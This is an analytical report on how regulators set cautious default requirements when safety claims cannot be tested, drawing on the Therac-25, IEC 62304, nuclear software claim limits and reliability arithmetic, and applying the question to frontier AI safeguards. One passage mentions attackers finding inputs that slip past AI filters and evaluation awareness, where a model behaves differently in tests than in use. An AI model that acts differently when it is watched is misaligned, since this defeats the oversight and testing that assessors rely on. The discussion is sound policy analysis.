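# How standards bodies set default safety requirements when safeguards cannot be tested

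## Who sets safety requirements and what they must take on trust

When a company claims that a feature of its machine (a safeguard) prevents an injury, a public authority decides how far to believe the claim and what to require before the machine goes into use. A test can often settle whether the claim is true, but some claims cannot feasibly be tested, and the authority must then set a requirement without knowing how safe the product is. A common approach is to assume that the safeguard may fail and require the same extra protection from every maker. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have all done this at times, and the companies that build the most powerful AI systems may come to be regulated in the same way.

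Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in late 1982. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than the electron mode, so a turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path before the beam came on. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block the beam when a part is out of place) enforced this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software written by a single programmer for many of those checks. Eleven machines were installed, and six known accidents involving massive overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a normal single dose of around 200.

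In March 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could produce it (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Its report did not justify either number, and it left out any remaining programming errors because it said extensive testing had reduced them. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose in early 1986, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible, and a month later it told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's evidence in the Yakima case included a probabilistic risk assessment, so the company used a number that nobody had checked as a reason not to investigate a burn.

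The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was not well placed to check it either. In 1986 one of its reviewers complained that AECL seemed to have neither proper software specifications nor a software test plan. At a meeting with users in March 1987, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the company had tested its latest changes but had not documented the tests. The manager also said that independent evaluation of the software "might not be possible" and that users could not have the source code. Later that year AECL did send test data, but an FDA reviewer noticed that the figures showed the opposite of what AECL meant them to show. The manager said that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and promised a corrected sheet.

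By February 1987 the FDA had stopped relying on the software. The last of the six overdoses, again at Yakima, involved a counter that could hold no number above 255 and so rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. A zero made the program skip its check of the turntable, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. AECL had a simple correction ready, but on 10 February the FDA told the company that its repair plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable, which AECL had announced to its customers a week before. The FDA also wanted the known software faults corrected. The interlock would hold the beam back even if the rest of the code was unsound, and nobody at the agency could judge whether it was. Eight days later the director of the FDA's radiological products division wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find all the ways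 in which the software could fail, and that past experience gave no reason to think this fault was the last.

### Regulators, standards bodies, certifiers and vendors

AECL was the vendor, the company that makes or sells the product and claims it is safe. The FDA was the regulator, a public authority with legal power to set conditions, stop sales or press for a recall. Two other kinds of organisation usually act as intermediaries between them. A standards body publishes technical documents agreed by committees of experts, but it cannot forbid anything. The International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this worldwide. In Europe, CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical equipment and ETSI covers telecommunications. A certifier examines a vendor's product or processes against a law or a standard and issues a certificate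 if it is satisfied. EU law calls a certifier designated by a national government a "notified body". This report uses "assessor" for whoever judges the vendor's claim when it doesn't matter whether that is a regulator or a certifier.

These roles overlap. The experts who draft European standards come from industry, public authorities, consumer and environmental organisations, trade unions and universities (Eunews, *Technical standards for businesses*, 2026), and industry can hold the chair. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) reports that people from Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA lead the work on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and that NVIDIA also leads the work on the international report about AI in such systems. Vendors have these roles because they employ most of the people who understand the technology, so a standards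 body has to take some things on trust from the same firms whose products its standards will govern.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standard-setting, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards get their legal force from a division of labour with legislation. Legislation sets broad, mandatory essential requirements, such as that a device must not endanger patients, and standards supply the technical detail of how to meet them. The environmental group ECOS (2026) wants the EU to preserve this division.

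A standard that does this is called a harmonised standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a request that sets out what the standard must contain and when it is due. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts. Its experts write the draft, but since a change to the law in 2022, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt it. The Commission and the organisation then check the text against the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

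That publication creates a presumption of conformity. If a vendor follows the standard, the authorities will treat the product as meeting the essential requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to those requirements. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that a listing in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard deals with every necessary aspect of a product.

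A vendor may ignore an accepted standard and choose another technical solution, as the European Commission explains. The same applies to medical devices, according to *Guidance on Standardisation for Medical Devices* (2024) from MDCG, the EU's coordination group for that sector. EUbusiness's statement that accepted standards "become part of EU law" is therefore a little misleading about their status, though it describes their effect accurately. A vendor who doesn't follow the standard loses the presumption of conformity and has to prove compliance from scratch, to an assessor who may have no agreed way of judging the proof. Myklebust and colleagues also expect certifiers to "require" standards in practice, and even technical reports, which are only informative. With more than 3,600 harmonised standards, following the standard is the normal route to the European market. That count comes from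 a Commission proposal published by the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, the Europaudvalget (2025).

A presumption of conformity applies only under the law that grants it, so the same standard can provide one in one country but not in another. The British government page *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market* states that goods made to EU harmonised standards and sold in Great Britain under the EU's CE mark get no presumption of conformity with the UK's own product regulations.

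European standards are also slow to produce, taking six years on average. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four. According to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when no full standard is ready. Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

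A harmonised standard lets an assessor check whether a product follows a document instead of judging whether it is safe. The committee that wrote the standard has to make the safety judgement, and it must still set a requirement even if its members, like the assessor, have no way to test a safeguard.

### Risk, and credit for a safeguard

What they put there depends on how much risk they think remains. In its simplest form risk is likelihood multiplied by severity:

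risk = (how often the harm occurs) × (how bad it is)

The FDA's recall classes also combine the severity and probability of harm, but in words. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or for which the probability of serious harm is remote. Class I covers those with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. After the second Therac-25 accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the FDA put the recall in Class II. In May 1987 it settled on Class I. The severity of an overdose had not changed, so the new classification mainly reflected a change in the agency's view of how likely one was.

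A safeguard lowers one of the two factors, usually the likelihood. Credit is how much of that reduction an assessor lets the vendor count. Suppose a fault would injure a patient once a year without a safeguard, and the vendor claims its safeguard stops the fault 9,999 times in 10,000. The expected injury rate for the same device then depends on the assessor's confidence in the safeguard. With full credit, the rate is one injury in 10,000 years. If the evidence persuades the assessor only that the safeguard works 99 times in 100, the rate is one injury in 100 years. With no credit, it is one a year.

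AECL's second safety analysis of the Therac-25, for example, was finished in 1988 and gave the software "no credit" for limiting the consequences of an accident that a software fault could start. In their sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, Leveson and Turner call this rule reasonable and conservative. For the likelihood of software faults, AECL used one general figure of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, based on the machine's record in use. Leveson and Turner are less satisfied with this figure, and compare it to assigning the same failure rate to every possible failure of a car.

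AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. For beam shut-off and dose calibration the inspection turned up no path through the program that would make it misbehave, and AECL added no further interlocks. For the functions that spread the beam and select its energy, it likewise turned up no faulty path, but the code was so complex and the time so short that this gave little assurance. Those two functions got interlocks that worked independently of the computer. The inspection had found no error in either group, and the difference in treatment came from how much confidence a clean result deserved. (Leveson and Turner doubt that any of this code was simple enough to earn the credit it got.)

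### Performance, design and process requirements

Once an assessor has decided how much credit to give a safeguard, they can write the requirement in different ways, and their choice determines what someone must later verify.

A performance requirement specifies a result and lets the vendor choose how to achieve it. In the process industries, for example, engineers analyze the hazards and then assign each automatic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be. Any design that meets the required level is acceptable. Vendors tend to like this freedom, but the assessor must be able to tell whether a design meets that level.

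The FDA's demand for a turntable interlock was a design requirement, a rule that the vendor must build the product in a certain way. An inspector can open the machine and see whether the circuit is there. But a better design that the rule-setter never thought of may fail the inspection.

A process requirement specifies how the vendor must work. One example is EN 62304, the European version of the IEC's standard for medical device software. iTeh Standards' *Medical device software* (2006) summarises it as a common framework of processes, activities and tasks for developing and maintaining the software. An auditor can check the vendor's records to see whether it followed the required steps, but a vendor can follow every step and still ship a fatal error.

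A single standard may mix all of these. The EU's definition of a technical specification covers the levels of performance and safety a product must have, test methods, and production processes that affect the product. When nobody can measure the result, a performance requirement is hard to check, and a rule-setter will probably rely on the parts of a product or process that an inspector can see.

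### The cautious default, and the question for AI

A conservative default is a cautious requirement or assumption that applies unless accepted evidence justifies a different one. For example, the 2006 edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304, as quoted by the Johner Institute, required makers to assume that any software malfunction that could lead to a hazard had a 100 per cent probability of occurring.

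A rule-setter pools requirements when it holds safer and less safe vendors to the same requirement because it cannot tell them apart. Under that 2006 rule, vendors with superb programmers and vendors with careless ones all had to write down 100 per cent.

It is understandable that an assessor would do this and that the better maker would resent it. Whether it is good policy depends on what the assessor could have found out and how much effort that would have taken.

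Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They build safeguards into and around those models, such as training a model to refuse to help with weapons, and they publish claims about how well the safeguards work. Can an outside assessor confirm those claims well enough to support a decision about public safety, or is the assessor in the position of the FDA in February 1987? If no one can confirm them, will legislators and standards bodies hold every developer to the same cautious requirement, regardless of real differences between them?

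## What makes a safeguard untestable

A safety claim is untestable if no feasible test could confirm it to the degree the decision requires. A test can be anything an assessor does whose result depends on whether the claim is true, such as running the machine, reading its code or checking a mathematical proof. "Untestable" describes the claim rather than the safeguard, because an assessor can easily check that an interlock works 99 times in 100, but probably not that it fails only once in a billion uses.

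People also call a claim untestable when nobody has tested it yet. AECL put the chance of the Therac-25's computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, apparently without a proper software test plan. No amount of running the machine could have confirmed a number that small, but the missing plan was a separate failing that AECL could have fixed. If only the vendor has tested a claim, the assessor can't be sure that the vendor ran the test honestly and read the results correctly. The assessor could settle this by repeating the test, if the vendor gives them access. AECL refused to show users its source code, which stopped them from making checks that required it.

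Cost is harder to separate from untestability, because a tester with unlimited money could answer many questions that nobody ever will. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg calls these questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they are questions of fact that science cannot answer. One of his examples is whether 150 millirems of radiation, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted for the public, raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5 per cent. A direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

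A claim about a safeguard is testable but expensive if someone could realistically pay for the test and have the answer before the decision is due, even if the test would cost a vendor a year's profit. A vendor that won't pay has made a commercial choice. The line between "expensive" and "infeasible" is a matter of judgement, and it moves as testing gets cheaper.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

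Suppose a safeguard acts only on demand, as a reactor's emergency shutdown system does, and fails with probability p each time. If the demands are independent, the probability that it handles n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester wants to show that p is below 1 in 10,000. The danger is that a system exactly that bad gets lucky and passes. So the tester chooses n large enough that such a system would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

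(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a system at the limit would have failed the test at least 19 times in 20. For small p the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, or 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 for 99 per cent. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 47,000 demands for 95 per cent confidence.

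For safeguards that work continuously, it makes more sense to count failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time on one unit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
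| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

Running a thousand units side by side would cut the last figure to 340 years, which doesn't help much.

Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate far too low for anyone to confirm by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement is not unreasonable, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

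### Wear and design faults

Engineers do claim failure rates of this order for hardware without waiting 340,000 years. They measure how often each part breaks, which takes much less time, and calculate how often several parts would break together. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, for unrelated reasons, both fail together about once in a million demands.

This works for random hardware failures, which IEC 61508 defines as failures that happen at unpredictable times because the hardware degrades (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it, according to the IEC's online dictionary (Electropedia, *systematic failure*, 2014). The Therac-25 counter that rolled over to zero on every 256th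 pass is an example. It never wore out, and every machine running the same program had the same fault. A second computer with the same software and inputs would have skipped the turntable check at the same moment as the first.

According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures. Systematic failures still have a rate, because the inputs that trigger a design fault arrive unpredictably, even though the fault is present from the start. The arithmetic above therefore still applies.

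A bridge that holds twice its rated load will almost certainly hold the rated load, whereas a program can run a safety check correctly 255 times and skip it on the next pass. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a study for the British nuclear safety authorities, argue that this discontinuity is why a successful test reveals so little about future behaviour. They conclude that assessors must assume even fairly small programs contain design faults. Many of those faults cause errors extremely rarely. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

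Systems that learn from data don't fit neatly into either category. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that machine-learning models are statistical, so assessors should count their wrong answers against the allowance for random failures. This works only if the training data represent the conditions of use. Assessors must also analyse the model, because the paper finds that vendors struggle to accumulate enough failure-free hours.

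### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines the main candidates for getting the same number in less than 340,000 years. Its example is a system allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If the system only just meets this requirement, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000.

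One approach is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each bug removed. The projected rate eventually reaches the target, but the bugs have to be found first, and waiting for the last one to appear would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

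Testers can also run the test faster than real life. For a system that handles one input a day, a tester who can run ten a second would need only about 1.3 years. But a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up. The tester also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Computers have become much faster and cheaper, and *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that simulation now makes far longer tests feasible. That still leaves doubt about the test equipment, especially the "oracle", the part that decides whether an answer is correct. If the oracle can miss a failure, even a billion clean results may be weak evidence that the system is safe.

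The most promising candidate was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the same program and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Each version can then be tested, and the combination is extremely reliable.

Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testers cannot show that a particular set of versions is independent, because they would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and those failures are too rare to measure. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours but two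 fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An assessor who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

Butler and Finelli conclude that society must either lower its reliability requirements or give up on confirming by experiment that systems meet them, and they like neither option. Regulators already faced this problem. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

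### What prior belief can and cannot add

An assessor usually knows something relevant before the test. For example, the vendor may have a good record, or the design may be simple. The assessor can use Bayesian statistics to include this knowledge, by stating a belief before the test (the prior) and updating it with the result.

Littlewood and Strigini first work out what happens with a prior meant to represent ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

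t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a million.

They then ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after the same 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions the assessor must already have put the chance at 46 per cent, and in another at almost 50. In both cases the conclusion comes almost entirely from what the assessor already believed, not from the test.

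A strong prior is legitimate if there are good grounds for it, and one source of grounds is the vendor's record with the same development method. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate, n successes out of n give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the method succeeds next time. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software. Combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini think the gain falls well short of what the strictest requirements need.

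I find it hard to see a way around this argument, but it is narrower than it sometimes sounds.

A reliability claim can be true even if testing cannot confirm it. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from years of use of very many copies. There is also no fixed limit to the reliability that testing can confirm, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Other writers have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but in their 2011 article they deny ever setting one. British nuclear guidance did set one, at 10⁻⁴. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports at least one meaningful case where quantification is possible. He warns that vendors who merely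 follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk in such cases, so an assessor shouldn't call a claim untestable just because it concerns software.

### When the future differs from the test

Sometimes a vendor has more than enough failure-free hours and the reliability claim is still unconfirmed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system in a safety function at SIL 3, the second-strictest grade, and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. The calculation requires only about 30 million, but it assumes that somebody noticed every failure and that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones. An operating system almost never receives the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shutdown, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could show that the distribution will stay the same.

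They insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar, and give an example of why. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating records the client receives will usually omit this mode because it seems irrelevant to normal use. If the combination occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

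Random testing can miss a harmful input that an attacker would find by searching for it. A filter that misses one harmful input in a million would pass a test of 30,000 random harmful inputs about 97 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds an input it misses can use that input every time. It is worth the vendor hiring people to attack the filter before release, but if they find nothing in a month, that shows only that those people, using those methods, found nothing in that time. The vendor can test whether the filter stops a list of known attacks, but not whether it will stop whatever attackers think of next, at least if the system is too complex to analyse completely. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can also make the model behave differently in tests than in use.

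In other cases nobody can create the conditions at all. Engineers can build and run a full-size prototype of a jet engine, but Weinberg notes that they cannot do this for something like the Aswan Dam, which may also have to last a century. In another of his examples, directly measuring an accident rate of one in 10 million reactor-years would mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way the reactor might fail. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* contrasts these rare accidents with road deaths, which are common enough for statisticians to predict the yearly total very well.

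### A parachute, a hidden function and a promise

A single-use emergency parachute cannot be tested before a pilot relies on it, because the test would use it up. But the maker can pick 3,000 at random from the production line and drop them all. If every one opens, the maker has shown with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. The assessor must also check that the pilot's parachute belongs to the same population, with the same fabric, packing and storage, all of which an inspector can examine. So the claim is testable even though the pilot's own parachute is not. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10 million would take 30 million drops, and would be untestable for the same reason as the claim about flight software.

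Suppose a vendor says that its program contains no hidden function, such as a secret command that switches off a safety check. Finding one would refute the claim, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. Weinberg makes the same point about pollution, arguing that no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is completely harmless. Some claims of absence can be tested by checking every possibility. An assessor can try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock, for example. But if the secret command is a 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 585 years.

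Reading the code is a much better test than guessing. If the program is short and the vendor hands over the source, an assessor may be able to account for every line, and then needs to confirm that the machine runs that same program. A clean inspection of millions of lines gives much weaker assurance. A mathematical proof could in principle do better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The claim is testable for some programs and untestable for others. If the program is small but the vendor won't show the code, the vendor's refusal is what prevents the test.

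A firm that promises to stop operating in an emergency is claiming that it can stop and that its directors will choose to, even when stopping would cost a great deal of money and they are not sure the danger is real. An inspector can test the first claim with an unannounced drill, but a drill can't reproduce the directors' choice, because the participants know, or soon find out, that operations will resume the same afternoon. Weinberg argues that social science can sometimes predict how large groups behave on average but does badly with particular individuals. For the same reason, other firms' records on such promises are weak evidence of what this firm will do.

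The firm's own record would be better evidence, but serious emergencies are rare. If the firm had kept its promise in three earlier emergencies, the formula for a vendor's track record would give a 4 in 5 chance that it would do so again. That estimate assumes that the next emergency is like the earlier ones and that the same people are still in charge.

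## Assuming failure and capping credit

An assessor who cannot confirm a claim about a safeguard still has to decide how much credit to give the safeguard. A cautious assessor can assume that it will fail and give it no credit, or can give it some credit up to a cap. Makers of medical devices have to assume failure when they classify their software under IEC 62304. Britain's nuclear regulator caps the credit it gives to the computers that protect reactors.

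### The 100 per cent rule for medical software

IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes. In the 2006 edition, class C was for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B was for lesser injuries, and class A was for software that could not injure anyone. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

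The class determines how much work the maker has to do and document, but does not set a maximum failure rate. The amended text that iTeh Standards publishes requires every maker to test the finished software system. For classes B and C, the maker must also verify the separate units of the program, and only class C requires a detailed design for each unit.

Makers normally judge a risk by its severity and its likelihood. The 2006 edition set the likelihood at 100 per cent because, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, experts had not agreed on how to use traditional statistics to calculate it for software. Under that assumption, programs differ only in the severity of their risks. A companion guide, IEC/TR 80002-1, advises makers to look for what could go wrong instead of estimating how often it will, and to judge most software risks by severity alone.

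Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), written by experts from notified bodies and device makers, explained how to apply the rule. A maker started by assuming class C and could move to a lower class by showing that a failure could not seriously hurt anyone, or by adding a hardware safeguard that made the risk acceptable. The safeguard lowered the class by one step at most. Training, warnings in the manual and a doctor's review of the output did not lower it.

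### What the 2015 amendment kept

Published accounts of the amendment differ. The Johner Institute writes that the amendment deleted the 100 per cent requirement, while IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Guide* still lists 100 per cent as the assumed rate of failure for classification. The amended standard, as the Johner Institute itself quotes it, includes the sentence "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", which applies when a maker determines the class of a software system. The amendment kept this assumption for classification but removed the broader sentence, which readers could take to cover every risk calculation. When makers estimate the overall risk of a device, they may use a lower probability if they can support it.

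The amendment made a larger change to the credit for safeguards outside the software. The new clause 4.3, published by iTeh Standards, removes the one-step limit on that credit and allows the safeguards to be hardware, an independent software system or health care procedures. If the risk is acceptable with these safeguards in place, the software goes into class A, even if a failure without them could have killed someone. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software goes into class C when the possible harm is death or serious injury, and into class B for less serious harm.

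### An infusion pump with and without a limiter

Suppose software sets the motor speed of a pump that delivers morphine into a patient's vein. If the motor runs too fast, the patient may stop breathing. The maker has sold the pump for ten years and knows of no such failure, but this record does not affect classification.

The maker assumes that the software will run the motor too fast. Suppose that 3 in 10 patients who receive the overdose would die before a nurse noticed. The probability of death, given the assumed failure, is

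1 × 0.3 = 0.3

That is plainly unacceptable, so the software belongs in class C under either version of the rule.

The maker now adds a mechanical valve that holds the flow to a safe rate whatever the motor does. The valve contains no software and sticks open once in 10,000 times. The probability becomes

1 × 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003

If the maker's criteria treat 3 in 100,000 as acceptable, the software drops from class C to class B under the 2006 rule and to class A under the amendment. The software itself is no better than before. The patient's safety now depends on a valve, and the maker can confirm the valve's failure rate with about 30,000 trials. (The amendment refers makers to the risk management standard ISO 14971 for what counts as acceptable, and ISO 14971 leaves that decision largely to the maker's management.)

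Suppose instead that the limiter is a second computer that monitors the flow and cuts the power. Under the 2006 rule, this limiter would not have lowered the class of the pump's software, because it is not pure hardware. Team-NB adds that the limiter's own software would also have been in class C, because it guards against a fatal risk.

| Pump design | Class of the pump's software, 2006 | Class of the pump's software, 2015 |
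|---|---|---|
| No limiter | C | C |
| Mechanical limiter, remaining risk acceptable | B | A |
| Limiter with its own software | C | A if the remaining risk is acceptable, otherwise C |

The amendment weakened the default most in the last row. A maker can now count on one program to catch another's failures, but an assessor may find the checking program's failure rate as hard to confirm as that of the program it checks.

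### Makers' complaints about the rule

The Johner Institute objects that a program sold on its own, such as one that displays a patient's medication, has no hardware around it to catch its errors. If the maker assumes that the program always shows the wrong drug, the risk will rarely be acceptable, and nobody could sell the product. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standard's working group, replies that the assumed 100 per cent probability of failure was meant only for choosing a safety class, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. The amendment resolves most of the objection, but the Johner Institute reports that some auditors still follow the 2006 wording, which did not make this distinction clear.

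The institute also suggests telling such auditors that a single successful test refutes the 100 per cent figure. That is true, but the committee chose the worst case because it needed a value for a calculation, not because anyone on it believed that all medical software always fails.

A better argument against the rule is that makers have some basis for estimating how often a program will fail. The institute thinks that a maker who follows good practice and tests nearly all the code should be able to assume at most one failure in 100 uses, even for a new program. The rule makes no allowance for this claim, though it is modest enough to test. About 300 representative uses without a failure would support it at 95 per cent confidence.

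The reply is that the class, as Team-NB explains, defines in advance how strict the development process must be, and at that point there may be no program to test. The institute's estimate also assumes careful development. If the estimate moved the software into class A, the maker could skip the detailed design and unit verification that made the estimate believable. This seems a good reason to ignore the failure rate of new software, but a weaker one for a program that hospitals have used for years. The amendment gives makers of such software a separate route to compliance, which takes account of reports from users.

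Other makers complained that auditors put nearly everything in class C. The 2006 definition of serious injury covered injuries that software caused "directly or indirectly". One maker told Team-NB's experts that an auditor can always think of a chain of events that ends in a death, and that it makes no difference how improbable the chain is when only the consequences count. The experts could offer only an industry position paper on the meaning of "indirectly". The amendment deleted "directly or indirectly" from the definition. But in the consolidated American edition, published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation in 2016, the introduction still includes an instruction to consider indirect harm, such as misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment.

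### The British nuclear limit

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gives credit for software but caps it. Its inspectors assess safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their guide to computers, NS-TAST-GD-046, includes a claim limit, the highest reliability an assessor will accept for a kind of system, however good the vendor's evidence. The seventh issue, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), sets the limit for any single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands. That issue made no technical changes to the sixth, and ONR has scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

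ONR expects a plant's operator to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands unless it can justify a lower failure rate. This default gives the system hardly any credit. The operator can claim more with evidence, up to a limit that depends on the system's class. Class 1 systems perform the functions that matter most for safety.

| Class of system | Techniques ONR expects at first | Claim ONR accepts at first | Best claim allowed |
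|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

An operator with better evidence gets more credit, but only up to the limit. ONR normally credits a class 2 system with 1 failure in 100 demands, though it will accept 1 in 1,000 if the hardware analysis supports that figure and the case for the software is strong. Because of the limit, a class 1 system that actually fails once in a million demands gets the same credit as one that fails once in 10,000.

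The figures in the table must hold with 95 to 99 per cent confidence, so ONR can set this limit and still accept that a computer may do better. For the plant-wide risk model, which uses best estimates, ONR may in particular circumstances let the operator assume that a computer fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

Other regulators have helped shape these expectations. One of ONR's sources on what operators can justifiably claim is *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*, a common position that nuclear regulators and their technical support organisations publish together. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) cites the common position's 2007 revision, which came from seven European regulators. By the 2018 edition of the common position, the group described itself as international. ONR also draws on the common position for the rule that the source code of a class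 1 system must be rigorously analysed. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association has a similar fallback, under which an operator that cannot demonstrate the necessary reliability of a reactor's protection computers with high confidence must provide a different means of protecting the reactor.

### Production excellence and independent confidence building

To earn credit for software, an operator must supply two kinds of evidence. The first, production excellence, shows that the vendor built the system well. The vendor should have followed accepted standards for safety software, worked under a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it against its specification before it leaves for the site, and the operator must show that it works with the rest of the plant once installed. For a class 1 reactor system,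 ONR gives the example of running the system on site for 12 months before active commissioning.

Independent confidence building is evidence from people outside the vendor who examine the finished system. They check the software completely, preferably with different methods from the vendor's, and review the design process and the tests. For any class of system, ONR expects the operator to make reasonable efforts to get the source code, and an operator who fails must show that it tried. For class 1 systems, the vendor or the outside team should also translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, in case something unwanted was introduced.

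The outside team should normally start only after the vendor has finished its own checks and repairs. If the team started earlier, it would be helping the vendor debug the program, and a clean final result would be weaker evidence of how well the vendor works. ONR also wanted any checkers separate from the operator's purchasing group to have financial autonomy and access to the operator's board.

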